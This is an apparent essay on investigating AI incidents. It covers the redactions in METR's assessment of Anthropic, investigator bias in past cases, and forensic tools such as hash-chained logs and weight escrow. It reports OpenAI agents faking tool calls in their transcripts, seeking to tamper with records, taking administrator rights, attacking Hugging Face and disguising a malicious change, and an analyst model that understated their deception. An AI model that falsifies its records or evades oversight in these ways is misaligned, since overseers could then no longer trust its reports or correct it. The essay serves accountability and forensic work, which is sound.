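Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an explanation of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff that Anthropic was still reviewing and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

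McCandlish's argument applies better to this assessment than to almost any incident report, because METR was studying the methods a rival would want to copy. It is also consistent with the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic itself decided which passages would help a rival, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Commercial and safety reasons could justify removing the same pages, so outsiders cannot tell which one led to any given redaction.

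Critics' best example is an earlier Anthropic document, the risk report of August 2026. In it, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

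The "roadmap" argument cannot explain that wording. Anthropic could have published the 1.97 figure in August without helping a competitor copy its methods, because the figure does not show how the company sped up its research. The public wording was technically compatible with the private estimate, so someone who read only the public version could not have noticed the difference in emphasis. METR found it only because Anthropic had shown it both versions, and Anthropic deserves some credit for that.

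Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company declined because disclosure could speed up other developers. Byrne replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

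Byrne is right that a parliamentary committee is not a rival developer. Anthropic could reply that committees leak and that, if it agreed to one request, legislatures in other countries would want the same. Those are reasons to limit the number of copies or to let members read the report in a secure room, but not strong reasons to refuse every legislature.

Mowshowitz is more forgiving. He wanted fewer redactions but would accept the redactions made if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the assessment. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that access to the full report would not depend on the company's consent.

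### Partial and delayed disclosure

Byrne's request is an example of tiered disclosure, in which more sensitive evidence goes to fewer people. According to PulseAugur, METR has proposed versions in which developers share information with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Readers with clearance could examine most trade secrets and attack methods without helping a competitor or a criminal, as long as none of them leaked the material.

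Each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. In 2026, attackers stole an access key for public models from METR and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. Cleared readers also cannot show the public why they agree or disagree with the original finding, so the public would still have to trust them. Even so, a second opinion from a legislature with its own technical advisers would be worth more than METR's word alone, though it would be worth much less if the developer picked the readers.

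A second team could repeat the analysis confidentially. The METR assessment is a good candidate because different analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic gave another group the same data and METR withheld its methods until that group had finished, the results would show how far the conclusion depends on who did the work. For the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could give the roughly 1,300 transcripts to researchers who had not worked with METR and ask them what the agents were trying to do. This would protect secrets nearly as well as a single review but take roughly twice as much staff time. It would not reveal errors in the data, because the developer would supply both teams.

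Delaying publication works best for secrets that lose value over time. Details of a software flaw may be safe to publish after a few months, and training methods become less useful to rivals as the technology moves on. METR's public report already identifies an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, according to The Indian Express. The investigator and the developer should agree on a release date before the inquiry begins, because a developer that can reconsider later will often find another reason to wait. Delay does much less to protect privacy, since a medical conversation may be just as sensitive in ten years.

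A two-year delay would also be a poor solution for the evidence in METR's assessment. METR had found nothing that seemed likely to stop further progress over the following 12 months, so evidence released after two years might come too late for the decisions it could inform. After an incident, investigators can instead publish in stages. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

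The easiest improvement is to describe what the developer removed, as METR has done for several reviews. For GPT-5, Sato listed three kinds of missing material and said that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. In March 2026, METR (2026) discussed the redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 after reading the unredacted text. In November, it reported that most of its best evidence was missing. These descriptions are informative because METR does not give every developer the same assurance, but they do not let readers check the findings.

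A more useful list would give the reason for each redaction, the kind of evidence removed, the conclusion that evidence supports and the date on which the secrecy should end. US courts expect something similar when a party to a lawsuit withholds documents as legally privileged. The party must describe the documents well enough for its opponent to contest the claim, and a judge can read the disputed pages in private. By contrast, Anthropic had final authority over each redaction in METR's report.

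## Does an investigator's stake in the outcome change the findings?

Anthropic's final say over redactions would matter less if companies under suspicion usually reached and released the same findings as outsiders. Supporters of self-investigation think a developer's knowledge outweighs its bias. People who favour invited, compulsory or public scrutiny think the bias is serious, though they disagree about how independent of the developer an investigator has to be. Too few AI incidents have had both an internal and an external inquiry to show who is right, but medicine has thousands of studies to compare, and older industries have a few accidents with unusually full records.

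### Drug studies and their sponsors

Researchers have compared medical studies by funding source for decades. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, they typically sort the trials of one class of drugs by declared funding and compare the outcomes. Andreas Lundh and four co-authors pooled such comparisons in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

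Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were more likely than studies with other funding to report that the drug or device worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 studies with other funding reported that the product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies also drew favourable overall conclusions more often (1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared findings on harms, and their estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

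Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the studies assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or reported the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). According to TranspariMED (2017), a campaign group, the reviewers suggested that sponsors can influence a study through how they frame its question and through selective reporting. For example, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, which could mislead doctors even if the trial were otherwise flawless. A check on published studies would also miss any trial that the company never published.

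A weakness of these comparisons is that nobody assigned the funding at random. If companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, some of the gap reflects better drugs. The review also found that conclusions agreed with a study's own results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Better drugs explain this less well, because a better drug should improve the results and the conclusions together. However, this finding comes from only six papers, the interval nearly includes no difference, and the reviewers rated the evidence on favourable conclusions as low quality.

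Recent data show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). Leaving the analysis entirely to industry staff made a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pools 49 animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs and finds larger benefits in those without industry money. Even so, the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship and only 21 of 28 without it, although that difference may be due to chance. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate animal results, because it loses money if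 they exaggerate a drug's effect. AI developers similarly need to know the true cause of an incident to repair the model, but they may have much less interest in publishing it.

Drug trials are an imperfect guide to accident inquiries. A trial usually follows a protocol written in advance, whereas accident investigators choose many of their questions as they go. This gives an investigator's stake in the outcome more room to influence the findings, but the drug studies cannot show how much more.

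### Bhopal and the question of intent

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The reaction released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The dispute since then has largely been about whether someone put the water there on purpose.

Union Carbide gradually moved towards blaming sabotage for the Bhopal disaster. Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* reports that when the company presented the findings of its own inspection in March 1985, it had difficulty explaining how so much water had entered by accident, but its chairman, Warren Anderson, refused to "impute malice". The company later suggested sabotage to an Indian commission of inquiry and commissioned a report from the consultancy Arthur D. Little that supported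 the theory. Ashok Kalelkar's paper for a chemical engineering conference, *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (1988), argues that a disgruntled employee connected a hose directly to the tank. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power*, which is strongly critical of the company, objects that Kalelkar appeared as an independent consultant although he had been on Union Carbide's investigating team.

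The main rival theory is that the water came from workers washing out a filter elsewhere in the plant. An article from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists three objections: the water pressure seems to have been too low, closed valves blocked the route, and investigators found no water when they drilled into the connecting pipe two months later. The article also gives possible answers, since nobody knows which valves were open that night and the runaway reaction could have cleared the pipe.

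No later evidence has settled this to everyone's satisfaction. India's government was not neutral either, because it was building a case against Union Carbide. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians" reports that the government hoped to prove the company had taken shortcuts in the plant's design. A writer in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, thinks the whole truth will never come out, partly because vested interests interfered with the investigation.

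Each side favoured the theory that helped its case, as one would expect if a stake affects judgement, but one of them may still be right. Knowing which one is right would settle less than both sides implied. Even in the sabotage account, the worker only meant to spoil a batch of chemicals, so investigators would still have to explain why one person with a hose could cause a disaster on that scale at the plant.

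### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise told journalists that the other driver had caused the accident, and showed them a video that ended before its own car reached the pedestrian. By the next morning its leaders knew that the car had dragged her, but they did not change the public statement. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In the second report, eight days after the crash, Cruise stated that there were no updates.

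NHTSA discovered the omission because it had the raw evidence. On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise had sent it a 45-second video that included the dragging. With only the written reports, NHTSA would not have known about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

Cruise and GM then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But the lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. In their view, Cruise's staff had tried to show officials the full video but failed because of a bad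 internet connection.

The lawyers based that judgement on one side's memories and documents, since they did not interview the regulators. DMV officials insisted they had never seen the full video, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not establish whether they had. The lawyers also included second-hand accounts of an employee saying "we dodged a bullet" when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

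In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The admission concerns a written report, while the hired lawyers had concentrated on the meetings, so it does not flatly contradict them. They had traced the written omission to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. A company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial. Even so, the lawyers were most lenient on intent, where Cruise had the most to lose.

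Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but revealed nothing about GM's, even though GM had pressed Cruise to mention the dragging in its third report. Smith also criticised the redactions in the technical annex, where Cruise had hidden even the number of cameras on its car.

The lawyers may have lost some evidence because of layoffs at Cruise. According to Luu, who wrote detailed notes on the report, two remote operators had given potentially important statements to an earlier internal review. The lawyers learned of these statements only after the layoffs in December. One operator then declined an interview and the other did not reply.

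### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

In May and June 2023, hackers with suspected links to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's service, including the US State Department. They got in by forging credentials with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had designed itself, which relied on a type of log that Microsoft charged extra for.

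Microsoft published its explanation on September 6, saying the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft had worked out that such a leak was technically possible, but had no logs showing the key in a crash dump and had never found a dump that contained it. The Board's inquiry got Microsoft to correct the statement.

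Microsoft's staff realised this soon after publication and told the Board in November, but the company did not issue the correction to customers until March 12, 2024. By then it had spent months investigating 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption, and it still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

This case is unusually clear because Microsoft itself admitted the error. Its investigators did not believe the mistaken explanation for long, and the company cooperated fully with the Board, but it failed in what it told the public. Microsoft said it had been debating when to publish an update as its investigation progressed, and it may have hoped to replace the wrong answer with the right one. But it could have withdrawn the crash-dump explanation before it had another.

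The Board's wider criticism of Microsoft's security is slightly weaker evidence because the Board judged the company partly against practices that other cloud providers, including some competitors, described in interviews.

### Boeing and the wrong question

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions based on readings from a single sensor.

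Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had approved the 737 MAX, both suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the rules. After an 18-month investigation, staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules themselves were flawed. Boeing's claim of compliance addressed its legal position, but the public needed to know why the planes had crashed and what Boeing had told pilots and officials.

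The committee's staff accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says* summarises their finding that the company had hidden the existence of MCAS from pilots and withheld crucial information from the FAA. The committee had evidence that wreckage could not have supplied, including two dozen official interviews, accounts from whistleblowers and about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

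The committee had a stake in the outcome. Only the Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and politicians benefit from exposing a dramatic failure. The committee reduced that problem by publishing interview transcripts and other documents with its conclusions. The FAA had a more direct conflict of interest, because a fault in the certification was also a fault in its own work. A public body with legal powers can therefore have as strong a stake as a company.

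### Evidence against a simple rule

Some company inquiries produce findings that hurt the company. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers called the suspension of Cruise's permit a "self-inflicted wound", and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for a thorough internal investigation and for publishing the results. Anthropic reversed its reassuring explanation of its models' break-ins in September 2026. In both cases the company paid for or did the investigation, and outsiders learned things they would have struggled to find out themselves.

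Investigators who make this kind of criticism may still be somewhat biased. By the time the lawyers blamed Cruise's leaders, its chief executive had already left. So had nine other people, including some key managers, whose departures Cruise linked to its response to the crash. Blaming former managers harms a company less than finding that its product is unsafe or that its parent company was involved.

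Investigators without a commercial stake can also get the cause wrong when they lack key evidence. In 1989 a cargo door tore off United Airlines Flight 811 near Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The NTSB concluded in 1990, without having recovered the door, that it had not been latched properly. After salvage crews retrieved the door from the Pacific, the NTSB replaced that report in 1992 and concluded that a faulty switch or wiring had probably unlatched the door.

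When METR investigated agents at OpenAI, its investigators misread a recurring word in the agents' messages until OpenAI supplied more transcripts. Outsiders may need a company's help to understand its evidence, so excluding everyone with a stake in the outcome can also remove the people who would notice an error.

### Why famous cases exaggerate the problem

The Bhopal, Cruise, Microsoft and Boeing cases cannot show how often company investigators mislead the public. People write about these cases because someone challenged the company's account. When a company explains an accident correctly, there is no scandal to report, so the inquiry is soon forgotten.

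Well-known inquiries can give a misleading picture of how often companies slant their findings. Suppose companies carry out 1,000 inquiries and slant 100 of them. Journalists, courts or regulators expose 30 of the slanted ones, while 9 of the 900 sound ones become well known for other reasons. Someone who studies only these 39 inquiries will find that 77% were slanted, although the true rate is 10%. They will also miss the 70 slanted inquiries that nobody exposed, so a low number of scandals would not prove that companies are honest.

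Hindsight adds to the effect. Microsoft's post looks reckless once readers know that no logs supported the crash-dump theory, but a cautious company could also publish a mistaken theory in good faith. Cochrane's reviewers largely avoided these problems by counting ordinary studies as well as notorious ones, so their modest ratios deserve more weight than any of the four stories. The stories are more useful for working out how a stake affects an inquiry.

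### Search, interpretation and release

An earlier medical review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, suggests that commercial pressure may bias a study's design, outcome and reporting. Accident inquiries have close equivalents of all three, since investigators decide what to search for and interpret what they find, and someone decides what to release.

| Where the stake acts | Example | Safeguard | What the safeguard cannot fix |
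|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Quinn Emanuel's lawyers did not interview the regulators. | An outsider sets the scope, can compel evidence and checks random samples for gaps. | A slanted reading of complete records |
| Interpretation | Sponsored drug studies drew conclusions that their results did not support. | A second team studies the same evidence before it learns the first team's answer. | Evidence that neither team received |
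| Release | Microsoft left its explanation uncorrected for six months. | The investigator can publish without the company's consent, and the company must correct errors by a deadline. | Mistakes that nobody has noticed |

A safeguard can work well and still leave an inquiry biased. A subpoena would have helped an investigator get GM's messages about the Cruise crash, but it would not have made Quinn Emanuel's lawyers judge intent less generously. METR was free to disagree with OpenAI, which protected its interpretation, but OpenAI still controlled the redactions and which dates were investigated. Publishing evidence lets outsiders dispute an interpretation, but only of the evidence that investigators collected. Disclosing who paid for an inquiry warns readers, but it does not change what evidence investigators can get, what they examine or how they interpret it.

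Paying investigators from an industry-wide fund would give them less reason to please a particular company. It would do little to improve the search for evidence if the company still chose which records to hand over. The NTSB's party system addresses both the search for evidence and its interpretation, but only when companies with opposing interests take part.

In the Cruise and Microsoft cases, people inside the company knew the important facts long before the public did. In either case, requiring the company to correct its public statements promptly would have achieved more than replacing its technical experts. This pattern may be less common among little-known accidents, however, because concealment makes an accident more likely to become a scandal.

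### A fair test on AI incidents

A fair test would choose incidents by a rule set before the findings are known, such as including every incident above a certain severity that developers report to a regulator over two years. Counting the AI inquiries that later proved wrong would repeat the problem with famous cases. A developer's team and an outside team would each investigate from the same preserved copy of the evidence and deposit its conclusions with a third party before seeing the other's. Reviewers who did not know which team had written which report would then score how much each report blamed the model, the developer's staff, the customer or an attacker.

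If the developers' teams blamed their own models and staff less often than other teams did across many incidents, that would be good evidence that a stake in the outcome changes the findings. It would not show which team was right about a particular incident, because nobody would have the true answer to check against. The test would also miss incidents that developers never reported.

Researchers would know the true cause of a simulated incident, so they could check investigators' findings against it. They could simulate the blackout after secretly planting a malicious command, miswiring the simulator or training the agent to pursue the wrong aim. They could then randomly assign investigators to work for the developer, the power company or neither, and pay a bonus for findings that helped the client. If every investigator received identical files, differences between the groups would measure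 bias in interpretation. In a second version, investigators would choose which records to request, which would test whether their stake affects what evidence they look for. In a third, they would write one report for the client and another for the public, and the researchers would compare the two.

Suppose neutral investigators cleared the model half the time, and a stake raised that rate by as much as sponsorship raised favourable results in the Cochrane review. The test would then need roughly 200 independent findings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There will hopefully never be enough real catastrophes to provide that many, but researchers can simulate incidents and have several teams investigate each one.

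A bonus is also a much weaker incentive than a share sale or a criminal charge. Bias in the simulations would therefore be good reason to expect at least as much in real inquiries. But developers could not fairly claim that a finding of no bias cleared them, because the investigators in the simulations would have had so little to lose.

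## Can the records be trusted, and can outsiders check them?

A developer's investigators and outside investigators can be compared fairly only if both start from the same preserved copy of the evidence. After an AI incident, that copy may not exist. Some evidence is lost within seconds, the AI agents under investigation may have changed some of the rest, and outsiders usually get what remains from the company they are investigating.

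### What disappears first

Investigators of computer incidents collect evidence in order of volatility, first copying whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this order to AI systems and rank nine kinds of evidence, starting with the most fragile.

| Rank | Evidence | What decides whether it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internal activity in the AI chip's memory | The chip may overwrite it within a single request. Recovery usually requires special recording set up in advance. |
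| 2 | The assembled context: the full text given to the model, including standing instructions and retrieved documents | It usually vanishes with the request unless the serving software logs it. |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Someone must already be recording the traffic. |
| 4 | The working memory of the computer that runs the agent's software | Ordinary forensic tools can copy it but are poor at interpreting it. |
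| 5 | Server logs | Someone must have switched logging on. |
| 6 | Document stores that the model searches | They change whenever staff add, remove or re-index documents. |
| 7 | Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory | The agent's software must record them, which is increasingly common. |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | They are stable, but only their holder can copy them. |
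| 9 | Training data and training records | They are the most stable evidence and usually stay with the developer. |

Each party should first copy the evidence within its reach that is most likely to be lost, even if something more durable would explain more. On the night of the blackout, the power company's staff should save the memory of the machine running the agent before they restart it, then export the logs and freeze the maintenance tickets. The developer should save the full text that went into the model. It can copy the weights later, unless it is about to replace or delete them.

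The evidence in the top three rows will usually be gone before anyone knows there has been an accident, so a company has to decide beforehand whether to record it. Of the three, the assembled context is probably the most useful for the storage it needs. It is text, so it takes up little space, and in the blackout it would show whether a planted command reached the model. The model's internal activity takes up far more space, and an investigator who has the weights and the exact context can recalculate much of it.

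The ranking describes how quickly evidence decays when nobody interferes with it. It lists an agent's saved traces among the more durable evidence, but in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents were trying to falsify their own traces.

### Altered and missing records at OpenAI

METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied, or about 7%. Where a call was faked, the transcript does not show what the agent really ran or what came back. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%.

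The transcripts are also missing recent activity that was erased when the agents' environments sometimes reset. Most lack a small amount, and an unknown fraction seem to end early. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but messages it had already posted stayed on the board, so investigators could find gaps by looking for messages that no transcript accounted for.

METR used this method when it traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to their source. It believes that the transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, so most of the shortfall comes from gaps in the transcripts it had rather than from missing agents. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The method also starts from messages that survived on the board, so it cannot reveal deleted messages or agents that never posted.

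Agents could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on July 20, because by July 19 they had obtained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it. In the transcripts METR read, agents sometimes tried to change or delete messages, but METR saw no attempt succeed. It had no transcripts from the July 19 break-in, so it could not check the period when the agents had the best opportunity.

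Agents also used channels other than the board. OpenAI estimated that it held at least 95% of the messages agents had sent one another through Artifactory. METR found this consistent with what it knew but did not investigate it carefully. Agents had also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, though scans of the transcripts suggested that these channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication.

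OpenAI assured the team that the transcripts were unredacted. The team noticed nothing to contradict this, but it had no technical way to confirm it.

### Why METR still trusts its main findings

All the fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot. It looked for subtler ones, and for agents that had faked many results to achieve a goal, and found neither. Its main argument against undetected tampering is that such tampering would have to be much better than the crude tests it saw, and agents that had managed it would probably have left some attempts of intermediate quality. METR also saw no messages announcing such a success, although it did not search thoroughly.

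The agents' aims are also reassuring. They targeted the scorer and showed little interest in changing their chains of thought, which are the main evidence for why they attacked Hugging Face.

I find this argument about intermediate attempts convincing for faked tool calls, where agents improved their methods in stages. It is less convincing for the message board, because an agent with administrator rights might delete a message in one step and leave no failed attempts. There, METR relies more on the fact that the agents had little reason to delete anything.

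The large findings do not depend on a few transcripts. Small fakes in 7% of transcripts could hardly reverse the finding that the great majority of agents already on the board joined the attack. Hugging Face's own logs also confirm the break-in. The findings most at risk are those that something did not happen, such as large-scale faking, because successful concealment would look the same.

### A suspect model as the analyst

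The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence, although the same model had carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Sol agents, often directing large groups of other agents, searched them and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

The analysis contained serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much material in six days.

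The team found signs of a consistent bias, which would be worse than scattered mistakes. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as something harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the summary might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

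METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It worried that Sol's summaries understated deception and overstated the agents' teamwork. If so, the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less reliable than it looks, and the account of their large joint projects may be exaggerated. The estimate of how many agents took part is more reliable, because it depends less on Sol's judgement of what the agents meant.

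Investigators could have another company's model read the same transcripts, since it might have different biases. OpenAI would presumably object to sending its models' raw reasoning to a rival, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with its logs. The team could also plant transcripts with known deceptions among the real ones. If the analyst caught only 12 of 20 planted transcripts, that would be a reason to distrust its report that the rest were clean.

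### A log that reveals later changes

Technical tools can remove some of these doubts. They can help show that the records people use to infer an agent's intent are genuine, though none of them shows the intent itself.

A tamper-evident log gives each entry a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that can reveal a change to a file of weights. Each hash covers the entry and the previous hash, so it depends on every earlier entry.

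Suppose the power company's switching software logs four events during the blackout. It opens breakers 14, 22 and 31, and then alarm 40 sounds. In place of a real hash function, we can use a simple rule that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash.

| Entry | Calculation | Original hash | Hash if someone later changes 22 to 23 |
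|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker 14 | 0 × 7 + 14 = 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Breaker 22 | 14 × 7 + 22 = 120 | 20 | 21 |
| Breaker 31 | 20 × 7 + 31 = 171 | 71 | 78 |
| Alarm 40 | 71 × 7 + 40 = 537 | 37 | 86 |

The software immediately sends the last hash, 37, to the energy regulator. If an employee later changes breaker 22 to breaker 23, the chain ends in 86 instead, and the regulator knows that someone has altered the log. If the employee deletes the second entry, the chain ends in 43, which doesn't match either. The employee can recalculate every hash in the company's copy so that it looks consistent, but can't change the number the regulator holds. A forger could easily find other entries that end in 37 under this toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a good modern hash.

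A successful check shows that the log has not changed since the company lodged its last hash, but the entries may still be wrong or incomplete. If the software had wrongly recorded breaker 23, the company would have lodged 86. If the software had never recorded the second command, the company would have lodged 43. In both cases, every later check would succeed. The regulator must also trust that nobody altered the entries before the company sent the hash, so a company that lodges a hash every minute leaves much less time for changes than one that lodges a hash every day.

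A mismatch also doesn't let the regulator recover the original log. If the company destroys the whole log, the regulator can use the number it still has to prove that a log existed, but not what it contained.

If OpenAI had regularly stored hashes of the message board outside the company, they would have shown whether agents had altered older messages on July 19. The hashes could also have exposed activity that a reset erased, if the logging software had already recorded it somewhere the agents could not reach. They would not have caught the faked tool calls, because the transcript already contained the false information when the software recorded it.

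To catch a false entry, investigators need a second record from a system the agent does not control. In the blackout, they could check the agent's claim that it had used the simulator against the substation's own log. If the substation also numbered each command it received, a missing entry in the agent's log would leave a gap in the sequence.

### Fingerprints and sealed copies of the weights

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that whoever holds the weights should hash and sign them after an incident. A matching hash proves that two files are identical, and the signature shows who vouched for the original. Neither proves that the hashed model was the one running when the harm occurred. A developer may run several versions at once and send different requests to each, or may have updated the model before anyone took the hash.

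"Model version attestation" is a verifiable, time-stamped link between a particular behaviour and the exact model, settings, documents and serving conditions that produced it. Providing this link is considered an unsolved problem, and the EU's AI Act does not define a way to do it. Without it, if an AI model caused a blackout by opening a power grid's circuit breakers, a regulator who tested a model afterwards would have to assume that it was the same one.

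A fingerprint is also of little use if the developer has deleted the weights. Under an escrow arrangement, a third party would keep a copy and release it only on agreed conditions, such as an order from an accident board. Escrow would prove that a file with the recorded fingerprint still exists, but investigators would still have to trust that the developer deposited the right model and that the third party kept it safe. METR could not run the main model from the July attack. If OpenAI had deposited that model in escrow, a later investigator would not depend on OpenAI's copy.

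The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at four bits each. They fit on one portable drive, so keeping a copy in escrow would cost little, but the copy would be easy to steal. The developer could encrypt it and divide the key among several holders so that none could open it alone. The holders could still conspire to open it, and the copy would be useless if too many parts of the key were lost.

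Because a re-run also depends on the saved files, settings and tools, a complete escrow deposit has to contain much more than the weights.

### Chips that sign a statement about their software

Hardware attestation could help establish the link between a model and its behaviour. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that modern processors and some AI chips can prove to a remote party that nobody has tampered with the code they run. Typically, the hardware takes a hash of the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer. An outsider compares the signed hash with the hash of software they have already examined.

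The claim is that genuine hardware, in a protected mode, loaded software with a particular hash. If that software also checks the hash of the weights, the claim can cover the model too. *FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), cites measurements in which the protection reduced an Nvidia H100 chip's output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. This is much less overhead than any cryptographic proof of a model's output requires.

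The checker has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and assume that the chip does not leak secrets through side effects such as timing or power use. Song adds that this protection works only on particular chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. I would add that the developer often has physical control of the machines, so it could attack them in ways a distant checker cannot see.

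Attested software can still contain mistakes. In the blackout, the developer could prove that it had served the approved model while the power company's faulty code sent the model's command to the wrong place. The power company would also need to attest its software, and even then the attestation would only show which faulty program had run.

### Checking an output by running the model again

An investigator who has the weights, the complete input and the random numbers used to choose the words can run the model again and compare the new output with the recorded one. A match shows that those weights would produce the recorded output, or something very close to it, since different chips round numbers slightly differently. Anyone without the weights has to trust whoever ran the model again.

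Several methods make the comparison more efficient or more reliable. Song describes TOPLOC, which stores only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and DiFR, which can almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed version of it. A public investigator with compulsory access could use such methods and might never need anything more elaborate. The public cannot use them to check a closed model, because it will not have the model's weights.

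### Proofs for people without the weights

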